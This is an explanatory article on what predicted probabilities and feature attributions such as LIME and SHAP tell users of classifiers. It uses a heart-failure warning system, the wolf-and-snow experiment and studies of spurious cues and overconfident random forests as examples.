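# What explanations and predicted probabilities tell the users of a classifier

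## What a classifier tells its user about one case

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case, such as a patient, a text or an image, to one of several classes. There may be only two classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", or thousands. A classifier learns from past cases whose correct class is known, and it gets some new cases wrong. In medicine, lending and the courts, the final decision therefore often stays with a person, who can follow the prediction or overrule it. A probability for the individual case, or an explanation of which features of the case drove the prediction, may help that person tell a reliable prediction from an unreliable one. Experiments are needed to test whether either does, and the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenters count as help.

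### A patient with heart failure

Cardiologists who remotely monitor patients with chronic heart failure need to catch decompensation early. This is a rapid worsening in which the heart can no longer meet the body's needs. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype warning system. Its model takes seven blood values, including hemoglobin, sodium and NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, and outputs the risk of decompensation as a percentage. The system alerts the doctor when the risk is above 67%. For example, the screen might show a patient's seven values, the label "decompensation", the figure 83%, and a ranked list of the values with a bar for each, the longest for NT-proBNP. The doctor can call the patient, change a dose, order more tests or take no action.

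The 83% is the classifier's *score*, the probability it gives to the class it predicts for this one case. Researchers also call it the classifier's confidence, which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) define in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* as the predicted probability of the most likely outcome. Because the score is for the most likely outcome, a patient at low risk can get a high score. A patient whose risk of decompensation is 10% gets the label "no decompensation" with a score of 0.90.

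The bars are a *local explanation*, which explains why the model made one prediction rather than how it works overall. This kind of local explanation is called a *feature attribution* because it gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The prototype computes these numbers with SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the credit among the features. LIME, another common method, fits a simpler model that approximates the classifier on inputs similar to the case. For an image, the attribution is usually shown as a *heatmap*, which colours the regions that influenced the prediction.

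The doctor is a user of the classifier, and users need different things from these outputs than developers do. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on explanations has served technical users, who want to debug and improve a model. A developer can look through hundreds of predictions, notice a pattern in the mistakes and retrain the model. The doctor has one patient and can't inspect or change the model, but she can check the input, since she may know of an infection or a skipped pill that the seven values don't record. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault after an afternoon of comparisons may be of little use to a doctor who has two minutes to read it.

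### Four questions about one prediction

A doctor looking at such a screen can easily confuse four questions: what the model predicted, what led to that prediction, how likely the prediction is to be right, and whether the model performs poorly on patients like this one.

The label shows what the model predicted, provided the doctor knows what it means. In the prototype's training data, a patient counted as decompensated if their medical record listed decompensation and they had received furosemide, a drug that drains fluid. This definition is close to what a cardiologist means by the term but not quite the same as "this patient will get worse next week".

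An attribution shows which features drove the prediction. A long bar for NT-proBNP means that this value moved the model's output a long way, not that NT-proBNP made the patient ill. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a 2026 review of heart damage from cancer drugs, likewise warns that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but need not cause the outcome. Nor does a long bar mean that the prediction is correct. The doctor can use the bars to judge that only indirectly. She can compare the ranking with her own knowledge and grow suspicious if, say, the model relied on sodium alone. Or she can notice that no feature stands out, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a possible sign of an uncertain prediction, though they add that to their knowledge nobody had yet tested the idea on people making decisions with a model's help. Both methods require mistaken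 predictions to come with odd-looking attributions, which is not guaranteed.

Some of the clinicians who saw the prototype took an explanation of a prediction as evidence of its reliability. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians about three kinds of explanation, and 12 ranked the SHAP bars first. When asked what the bars revealed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine participants answered favourably and five critically. The bars only break one output into parts and don't show how often the model has been right.

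The score is the output that indicates how likely the prediction is to be right, but only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are predicted correctly. Even a calibrated score may not tell users enough. A cardiologist with 40 years of practice told Haas and colleagues, "An 83% probability alone tells me little", and wanted to see how far the risk had moved from its starting value. The model's overall accuracy, 90% on a small test set, can't replace the score because it is the same for every patient.

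A score can match a classifier's accuracy across a whole group of patients even when the classifier handles one kind of patient badly. Suppose that a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 100 patients and predicts 80 of them correctly. Twenty of the 100 have kidney disease, which can raise NT-proBNP on its own, and the classifier predicts only 8 of these correctly, or 40%. It predicts 72 of the other 80 correctly. The patients with kidney disease form a *weak region*, a describable group of cases on which the classifier is much less accurate than it is overall. Every prediction in the region is an *underperforming prediction*, including the 8 correct ones. The 12 wrong ones are *high-confidence errors*, wrong predictions with a high score.

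The doctor would not notice this from the label, the score or the bars. She would need accuracy figures for groups of patients, which she may not be able to get. In 2023 *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined a risk model from the software company Epic that hundreds of hospitals had adopted since 2017. The company did not report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

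### How researchers measure help

In many studies, researchers ask users whether an explanation increases their trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians, who looked at five patients and a model's warning that each was at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within a day. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants' agreement that the explanation raised their trust in the model's predictions was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for explanations that showed which changes would lower the predicted risk, and 0.30 for rules. But the researchers had picked five high-risk patients, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they appeared to be at high risk. The study included no obvious false alarms, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

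Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a prediction. *Over-reliance* is following the classifier when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To tell which is happening, a researcher needs at least three numbers: the accuracy of the final decisions, the share of right predictions that users follow, and the share of wrong predictions that users follow. Accuracy is the most commonly reported, in 16 of the 22 experiments, but it can mislead badly on its own.

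With two classes, one equation links the three. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right predictions that users follow, and *w* the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. Then

accuracy of final decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

When *a* is large, the first term is much larger than the second. Realistic values come from an experiment that Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan published in 2019. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, close to guessing, and the model was right 87% of the time. The table applies that model to 100 reviews, with user behaviour made up for illustration.

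| User | Right predictions followed (of 87) | Wrong predictions followed (of 13) | Model errors caught | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 61 | 7 | 6 | 67 |
| Trusting | 78 | 11 | 2 | 80 |
| Always follows | 87 | 13 | 0 | 87 |

Anything that turns the wary user into the trusting one adds 13 correct decisions, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report a success. But the user now catches only two of the model's errors instead of six. The best result in the table belongs to a user who catches none and whose presence makes no difference to the decisions. The gain also disappears with a weaker model. If the model were right 60% of the time and the two users followed its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, each would make about 60 correct decisions.

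Something like this seems to have happened in Lai and Tan's experiment. Zhang and colleagues observe that explanations and accuracy figures made participants more willing to accept the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. The participants' accuracy still rose, because accepting more predictions was a good policy with that model.

The equation fails with more than two classes, because a user who rejects a wrong label can still choose another wrong one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that the user and the model may settle on a class that neither proposed at the start.

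Agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance, because a doctor who would have diagnosed decompensation anyway agrees with the model without relying on it. If both are wrong, the case looks like over-reliance. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore make a decision first, then see the prediction, and can then revise their decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this design to calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they started out wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they started out right and the model was wrong. A user who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

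Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and a model do better together than either would alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions, and found no clear case of complementary performance. On the fake hotel reviews, people reached 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone reached 87.0%. On a task of judging the nutrition of meals, people reached 46% alone and 74% with the model, which reached 75% by itself.

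A team can beat its better member only if the weaker one contributes something. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this by comparing actual decisions with a benchmark, which is the accuracy reached by ideally combining the person's own judgement with the model's recommendation. If the person's judgement adds no information, the benchmark is no higher than the model's accuracy alone, and no explanation can help the team beat the model. The cardiologist has a chance of improving on the model because she can ask the patient about breathlessness and swollen legs, but a layperson judging a hotel review usually has no such advantage.

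On average, people working with AI still do not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images). People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The same researchers' 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. It mostly covered older kinds of AI, which are closer to the classifiers discussed here. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research cannot detect complementary performance. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains over people alone where the AI gave an explanation. That association is exploratory, and gains over people alone can rise while users catch fewer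 errors.

### What users say they want

In 2019 Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants imagined using a model to price a house, estimate their diabetes risk, judge a self-driving car or identify birds for an exam, and chose among cards showing twelve kinds of information. All of them understood feature attributions immediately, and they picked them on 143 of 248 occasions. They used attributions mainly to verify a decision, by comparing the model's ranking of features with their own and looking for a mismatch. Some participants drew conclusions that the attributions didn't support. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction and decided to change her diet rather than go to the gym, although the attribution didn't show what causes diabetes.

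Participants had more trouble with probabilities. Some needed the interviewer to explain what the certainty figure meant, and a high figure could lead people to abandon their own estimate. Participants easily understood overall accuracy, though one found it "too general" to explain what the car was doing at a particular moment. Several wanted to know how the model performed for people like themselves or on rainy days, in effect asking about its weak regions. Not everyone thought an explanation would let them check anything. One layperson doubted being able to judge a medical analysis and settled for the model's track record: "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine."

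These preferences concern paper mock-ups with placeholder content, and no one in the study had a real prediction to accept or reject. In interviews, participants said they wanted explanations most when the prediction contradicted their own view. When it matched, several saw little reason to look further, and one said they would "not even waste my time". A user who makes the same mistake as the model may therefore never read the explanation that could have exposed it.

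## LIME and the wolf classifier that relied on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tested it with people working with a real classifier. In one test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier and examined whether explanations helped people notice the problem. Other researchers have cited the result as evidence that explanations can reveal when a model relies on the wrong features.

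### Ten photographs of wolves and huskies

The researchers trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Snow was therefore a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to it. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

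The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that counted most towards the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

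| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 12 students who named snow at the start also speculated about other patterns. After seeing the explanations, students were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to a classifier's internals. It changes the input, measures how the output changes, and summarises the result in a simple formula. Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "Not bad" a 0.70 probability of being positive. To explain this, LIME first makes altered copies of the review by deleting words at random. Only four versions are possible here, counting the original and a blank text. LIME runs the classifier on each version and records the probability.

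It then gives each version a weight, so that versions close to the original count for more. The weight is

*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / *σ*²),

where *D* is the distance between the original and the version *z*, and *σ* is the *kernel width*, a setting that determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a measure called cosine distance for text. To keep the arithmetic simple, *D* is the share of words deleted in this made-up example.

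| Version | Probability of "positive" | Weight if *σ* = 0.5 | Weight if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| (blank) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Finally, LIME fits a linear model to these points. The model's output is a constant, plus one number if "not" is present and another if "bad" is present. LIME chooses all three numbers to bring the sums as close as possible to the classifier's probabilities, taking the weights into account. With *σ* = 0.5, "not" gets +0.56 and "bad" gets +0.16. These two coefficients are the explanation, which a user would see as two bars, both pointing towards "positive".

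In general, LIME looks for the explanation

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*) ], with *L* = Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the classifier's probability for the class in question, and *G* is a family of simple models, in this case linear. The list *z*′ has a one for each word that the version *z* still contains and a zero for each word removed. *L* is the sum of the weighted squared errors of the simple model *g*. *Ω* penalises complexity. It is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite otherwise, so the user never sees more than *K* bars. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by least squares, weighting each version's squared error by *π*(*z*).

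To alter a photograph, LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out, much as it deletes words from a text. In 2016, explaining how Inception, a large image classifier from Google, labelled one picture took about ten minutes, while a text explanation based on 5,000 altered copies took a few seconds.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features that a classifier uses. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them on average. But LIME can only attribute a prediction to the pieces it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no single patch can explain the prediction.

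### Why one prediction can get several explanations

With *σ* = 2 instead of 0.5, the coefficient for "not" in the example falls to +0.32 and the one for "bad" becomes −0.08, so "bad" now counts against a positive verdict even though the review and the classifier are the same. There is some basis for either sign, since deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.50, while adding "bad" to a blank text lowers it from 0.50 to 0.10. A narrow kernel mostly reflects the first comparison and a wide one mixes the two. The user's screen would not show which kernel produced the bars.

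The weights can also depend on which words LIME randomly deletes. If LIME never drew the version "not", the formula would fit the other three versions exactly and give "bad" a weight of −0.40 at any kernel width. This is very unlikely with four versions and 5,000 draws, but a 30-word review has more than a billion versions, and LIME draws only a tiny fraction of them.

The weights can make LIME's explanations of images less stable, according to *GLIME* (2023), although Ribeiro and colleagues expected them to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". With the default kernel width of 0.25, most altered pictures get so little weight that they barely count, and the explanation stabilizes very slowly as LIME draws more of them. Explanations of tabular data can also be unstable. *S-LIME* (2021) describes running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset and listing the five most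 important features each time, with only three features appearing consistently.

*OptiLIME* (2020) shows that a wider kernel makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the classifier's behaviour near the case. The choice of width matters most near the boundary between two classes. In a two-feature example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), kernel widths of 1 and 2 give similar attributions deep inside a class but clearly different ones close to the boundary. This is awkward for users, because cases near a boundary are often the ones they most need to check.

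Researchers still don't agree on how to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) lists the choice as an open question and calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME on an unchanged input disturbed the ranking of features more than sorting a numerical feature into bins did, even though binning changes the data itself. A user who hopes to catch errors by spotting an odd feature near the top of the list may therefore find it there in one run and not in the next.

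### What the experiment supports

The wolf experiment is decent evidence that explanations can expose a flaw in a whole model when the flaw is visible and viewers understand what they see. Another test in the same paper supports this. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. On religious and atheist websites it was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Non-experts in machine learning, recruited online, compared explanations from the two classifiers and were good at identifying the one that would do better in the real world.

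In the wolf experiment, every student saw the explanations second, so some might have worked out that the classifier relied on snow just by looking at the photographs again. No student judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations lower trust only when they should.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) addressed the first gap in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by repeating the task with 242 online participants, a similar set of photographs and a separate group that got no explanations. Participants studied the model's predictions and then guessed its output for new photographs. By the last of three rounds, people without explanations guessed 62.9% correctly, while people who had studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best of six methods, guessed 84.1% correctly. People shown heatmaps unrelated to the model guessed 61.4% correctly, so the gain did not come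 from closer attention alone. LIME was not among the six methods, but the result supports the original finding.

Users of a generally sound classifier already have reason to trust it and instead need to find the few predictions that are wrong. The students in the wolf experiment judged the classifier as a whole and did not have to accept or reject individual predictions. The explanations would not have helped them much with that task. Assuming that the ten photographs showed five wolves and five huskies, the classifier predicted "wolf" five times, four of them correctly, and relied on snow every time. A student who overruled all five predictions would have fixed one mistake and made four new ones.

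Ribeiro and colleagues studied trust in single predictions only with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the words in product reviews as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. Simulated users identified such predictions better with LIME's explanations than with those from three other methods. But under this definition, even a wrong prediction counts as trustworthy if it stays the same without those words.

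The paper even includes an explanation that makes an error more convincing. Inception labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues commented that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". That added trust may be reasonable for someone evaluating the model as a whole, but it makes someone who has to label this picture more likely to accept the wrong label.

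Colin and colleagues also tested explanations on the mistakes of a high-performing model. They chose kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused, and showed 241 people equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. None of the six kinds of heatmap helped. In the last round, people guessed the model's output correctly 58.8% of the time without heatmaps and between 54.1% and 62.6% with them. The researchers suspect the heatmaps didn't help because the two animals look so similar. A heatmap can show that the model used a fox's ears, but not which ear shape it associated with red foxes.

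### Spurious cues that nobody suspects

Snow is an easy cue to recognise because it is large and familiar. Almost half the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined separately whether attributions mark a spurious background and whether people act on those attributions.

Researchers placed birds against a sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and trained a classifier on the resulting pictures. It was right 97% of the time on backgrounds with no animal. They then compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with heatmaps for the background alone, and found that most of the methods did reveal the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, with LIME at 0.88. Against a stricter standard, which put all the importance on the background and none on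 the animal, LIME reached 0.59 and two other methods fell below 0.08.

For the second part, 54 people, most of them with experience in machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 across the three kinds of heatmap. For a model that had learned to associate each breed with its own background, such as Great Pyrenees with snow, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. A model trained on random labels got lower medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because participants could see that the breed names were wrong. Everyone saw heatmaps, so it is unclear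 how much the heatmaps contributed to the lower ratings.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations and varied how much people knew in advance. They planted three cues (a small hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Each cue appeared with only one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

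When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the flawed model used it, heatmaps from four attribution methods resembled an ideal heatmap of the tag, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. A user who already suspected the model of relying on a tag could therefore confirm it. For the blurred background, the similarities were only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three kinds of picture. Attribution methods highlight locations, so they are poorly suited to showing that a model relies on blur or on the sepia tint that Ribeiro and colleagues had mentioned.

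The four methods also highlighted tags that the model did not use. On dog photographs with a tag, the heatmaps of normal models matched the ideal heatmap of the tag with similarities of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for models that used the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had little basis for deciding whether the model relied on it.

For the 2022 study, researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw a heatmap, a concept test, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. For the concept test, a person names a concept, such as a hospital tag, and collects example pictures of it. The test then measures how strongly a class depends on that concept.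 The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. Heatmaps helped somewhat, lowering its median rating by a point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell below 3 only among people who had both the warning and the concept test, and that test works only if someone has already thought of the cue.

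*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of models that use a cue with explanations of models that don't. Someone who has just received a model from a supplier usually has no cue-free version to compare it with.

More recent work has strengthened the finding about false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The classifier trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Its chance of ranking a random dog as more doglike than a random cat was 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions,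 but 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

Five attribution methods nevertheless gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases, even for classifiers that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this figure, while whether the watermark had appeared with one class in training or equally with both explained 2% or 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter that doesn't use the classifier. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. They didn't test LIME, which may be less prone to this error because it removes patches of the picture and measures the effect on the classifier's output.

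Developers have a better chance of finding an unsuspected cue, because they can pool explanations from many cases. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up how important each part of the picture, such as the eyes or a watermark, is to the classifier across many images. A planted watermark stood out clearly once about 15% of the training data carried it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the sounds that explained a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them in words, and collected the recurring descriptions. A person can read that list without knowing what to look for, and the researchers used it to find a classifier that predicted applause from laughter.

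Pooling can also miss cues, because averaging may hide a cue that changes position between pictures or appears in only some of them, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns. Snow at the bottom of every wolf photograph would still show up in the average, but averaging might hide a hospital tag that technicians place in a different corner each time.

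## Shapley values and the confident mistake of a random forest

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, and the choice can flip the direction of a bar. SHAP, which produced the bars in the heart failure prototype, avoids this choice by dividing each prediction among the features according to a rule from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. Because the rule is exact, it is easy to check what information an attribution uses, and the correct answer for the case is not part of it.

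### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The Shapley value is a way to divide a sum fairly among the players who earned it together. If the players join the group one at a time, each player's share is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the sum is the difference between the classifier's output for this case and its average output.

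Suppose a classifier uses two features, A and B, and its output averages 0.40 across all patients. For one patient, the output is 0.70 if only A is known, 0.50 if only B is known, and 0.90 if both are known.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

So A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.15. For any number of features *M*, the attribution of feature *i* is

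*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! · (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only those features are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always ½, so the value for A is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.35, as in the table.

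The attributions always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, in this case 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, although it doesn't concern whether the prediction is correct. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy both this property and two other reasonable requirements. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its attribution must not fall.

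A doctor can't tell from the two bars that A and B interact, although the four outputs show it. A alone raises the output by 0.30 and B alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.10 appears only when both are known, and the rule gives half of it to each.

A classifier normally needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to simulate a missing one. The common version keeps the patient's value for A, fills in B with the values of other patients, and averages the outputs. This treats the features as independent and can create impossible patients, such as one with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. The result also depends on which other patients supply the values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference group. If the reference patients were sicker and their average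 output were 0.60, SHAP would have only 0.30 to divide among the features for the same prediction of 0.90.

The calculation also takes much more computation as features are added. Seven features have 128 possible sets, but 30 have more than a billion, so SHAP usually estimates the values. Like LIME, one estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to altered copies of the case, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley rule.

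### The same bars at 95% and 51% accuracy

Suppose two hospitals use this classifier and the same reference patients. At the first, the classifier is right for 95% of patients with these values of A and B. At the second, where many patients have another disease that affects both features, it is right for 51%. A patient with these values gets the same four outputs at either hospital, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90, and therefore the same bars, 0.35 and 0.15. The formula uses only the classifier's outputs, not the patients' actual diagnoses.

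At the second hospital the score of 0.90 is far too high, and the bars divide up that score. A confident prediction guarantees some long bars. If the average output is 0.50, the attributions for a prediction of 0.80 must add up to 0.30, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A user who takes long bars as a second reason to believe a high score is therefore, to some extent, counting the same evidence twice.

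### A random forest that was confident and wrong

Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman (2022), in *PERFEX*, constructed a case in which this could mislead a doctor. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on data with two features and two overlapping classes. It was right 76% of the time. In their scenario, a data scientist considers this accuracy good enough and gives the model to a doctor who doesn't know that the classes overlap.

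Their own algorithm for finding weak regions selected the cases where the first feature lay between 11.2 and 13.6. The forest classified only 51% of these correctly, little better than chance. From this region, the researchers took the points that the forest had misclassified with a score of at least 0.8. They ran LIME and SHAP on each point and calculated the difference between the absolute values of the two features' attributions. Both methods made one feature seem much more important than the other. A doctor looking at such a patient would see a wrong prediction presented with high confidence and an apparently clear reason.

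The way a forest computes its scores helps explain why they are high. A decision tree sorts cases into small groups through a series of tests on their features. The forest's score for a class is usually the share of trees that output that class (*Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, 2018). Each tree learns from a random sample of the training cases. In a widely used software package, it keeps splitting the sample until every group contains a single case, according to *AutoRegressive Planet Search* (2019), a paper on detecting planets around other stars. Where two classes overlap, such a tree gives a new patient the class of the one training patient in the same group, so its output does not reflect that the odds are even.

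A simplified calculation shows how this can produce high scores. Suppose each tree copies the class of the nearest patient in its sample. The usual kind of sample includes any given training patient about 63% of the time, so the nearest patient determines the output of about 63% of the trees, and the second nearest determines the output of another 23%. If the classes are evenly mixed, these two patients belong to the same class half the time, and the score is then at least 0.86. About half of the predictions in the region would therefore score above 0.8, even though they would be no more accurate than a coin flip. Real trees split on one feature at a time, so they only roughly copy the nearest patient. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* describes a simulated forest that classified cases as well as possible but estimated probabilities terribly. It also notes that forests tend to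 estimate probabilities well in practice, perhaps after calibration.

Walraven and colleagues attribute the lopsided explanations to the decision boundary, the line where the forest switches from one class to the other. The selected points lay close to this line. Where the line is vertical, only a change in the horizontal feature changes the class, so that feature looks decisive, and where the line is horizontal, the vertical feature does. A forest's boundary can twist repeatedly where the classes overlap, so a long bar in an explanation may reflect only the boundary's direction near that patient. This account fits LIME better than SHAP, because SHAP also uses the forest's outputs for reference cases far from the boundary.

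### What the demonstration leaves open

The selected points show that a wrong prediction can come with a high score and a lopsided explanation. Walraven and colleagues picked them because the predictions were wrong and confident, so the points give little indication of how often a doctor would encounter such a case. Almost any imperfect classifier makes some high-confidence errors, which a search will find.

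The researchers don't report how often predictions in the region with a score of at least 0.8 were right. The 51% covers every prediction in the region, including those with lower scores. If the high-scoring predictions were right 85% of the time, their scores would be about as reliable as they seemed, and the selected points would be the 15% expected to be wrong. A doctor who ignored the classifier for all such patients would then lose good advice. If the high-scoring predictions were right only about half the time, as in the simplified forest, their scores would be seriously misleading. The researchers also don't report the attributions for correct predictions with similar scores.

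That second comparison would be useful to users. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a prediction might be uncertain if no feature stands out. The selected points are counterexamples, but a warning sign can be useful even if it misses some errors. To judge this one, users would need to know whether lopsided bars are as common among wrong predictions as among right ones with the same score.

No users took part either, so we can only conjecture that a doctor would trust these predictions more after seeing the bars. This is plausible, because many of the clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues took SHAP bars as evidence of reliability. The argument from the formula is stronger than the demonstration because it holds for every classifier and doesn't depend on which points someone selects.

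### Different methods, different reasons

A doctor who checks one explanation against another may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attributions. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about whether the top features, their order and their direction matched across methods. They did not mind differences in the numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One participant described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision according to one method and against it according to another.

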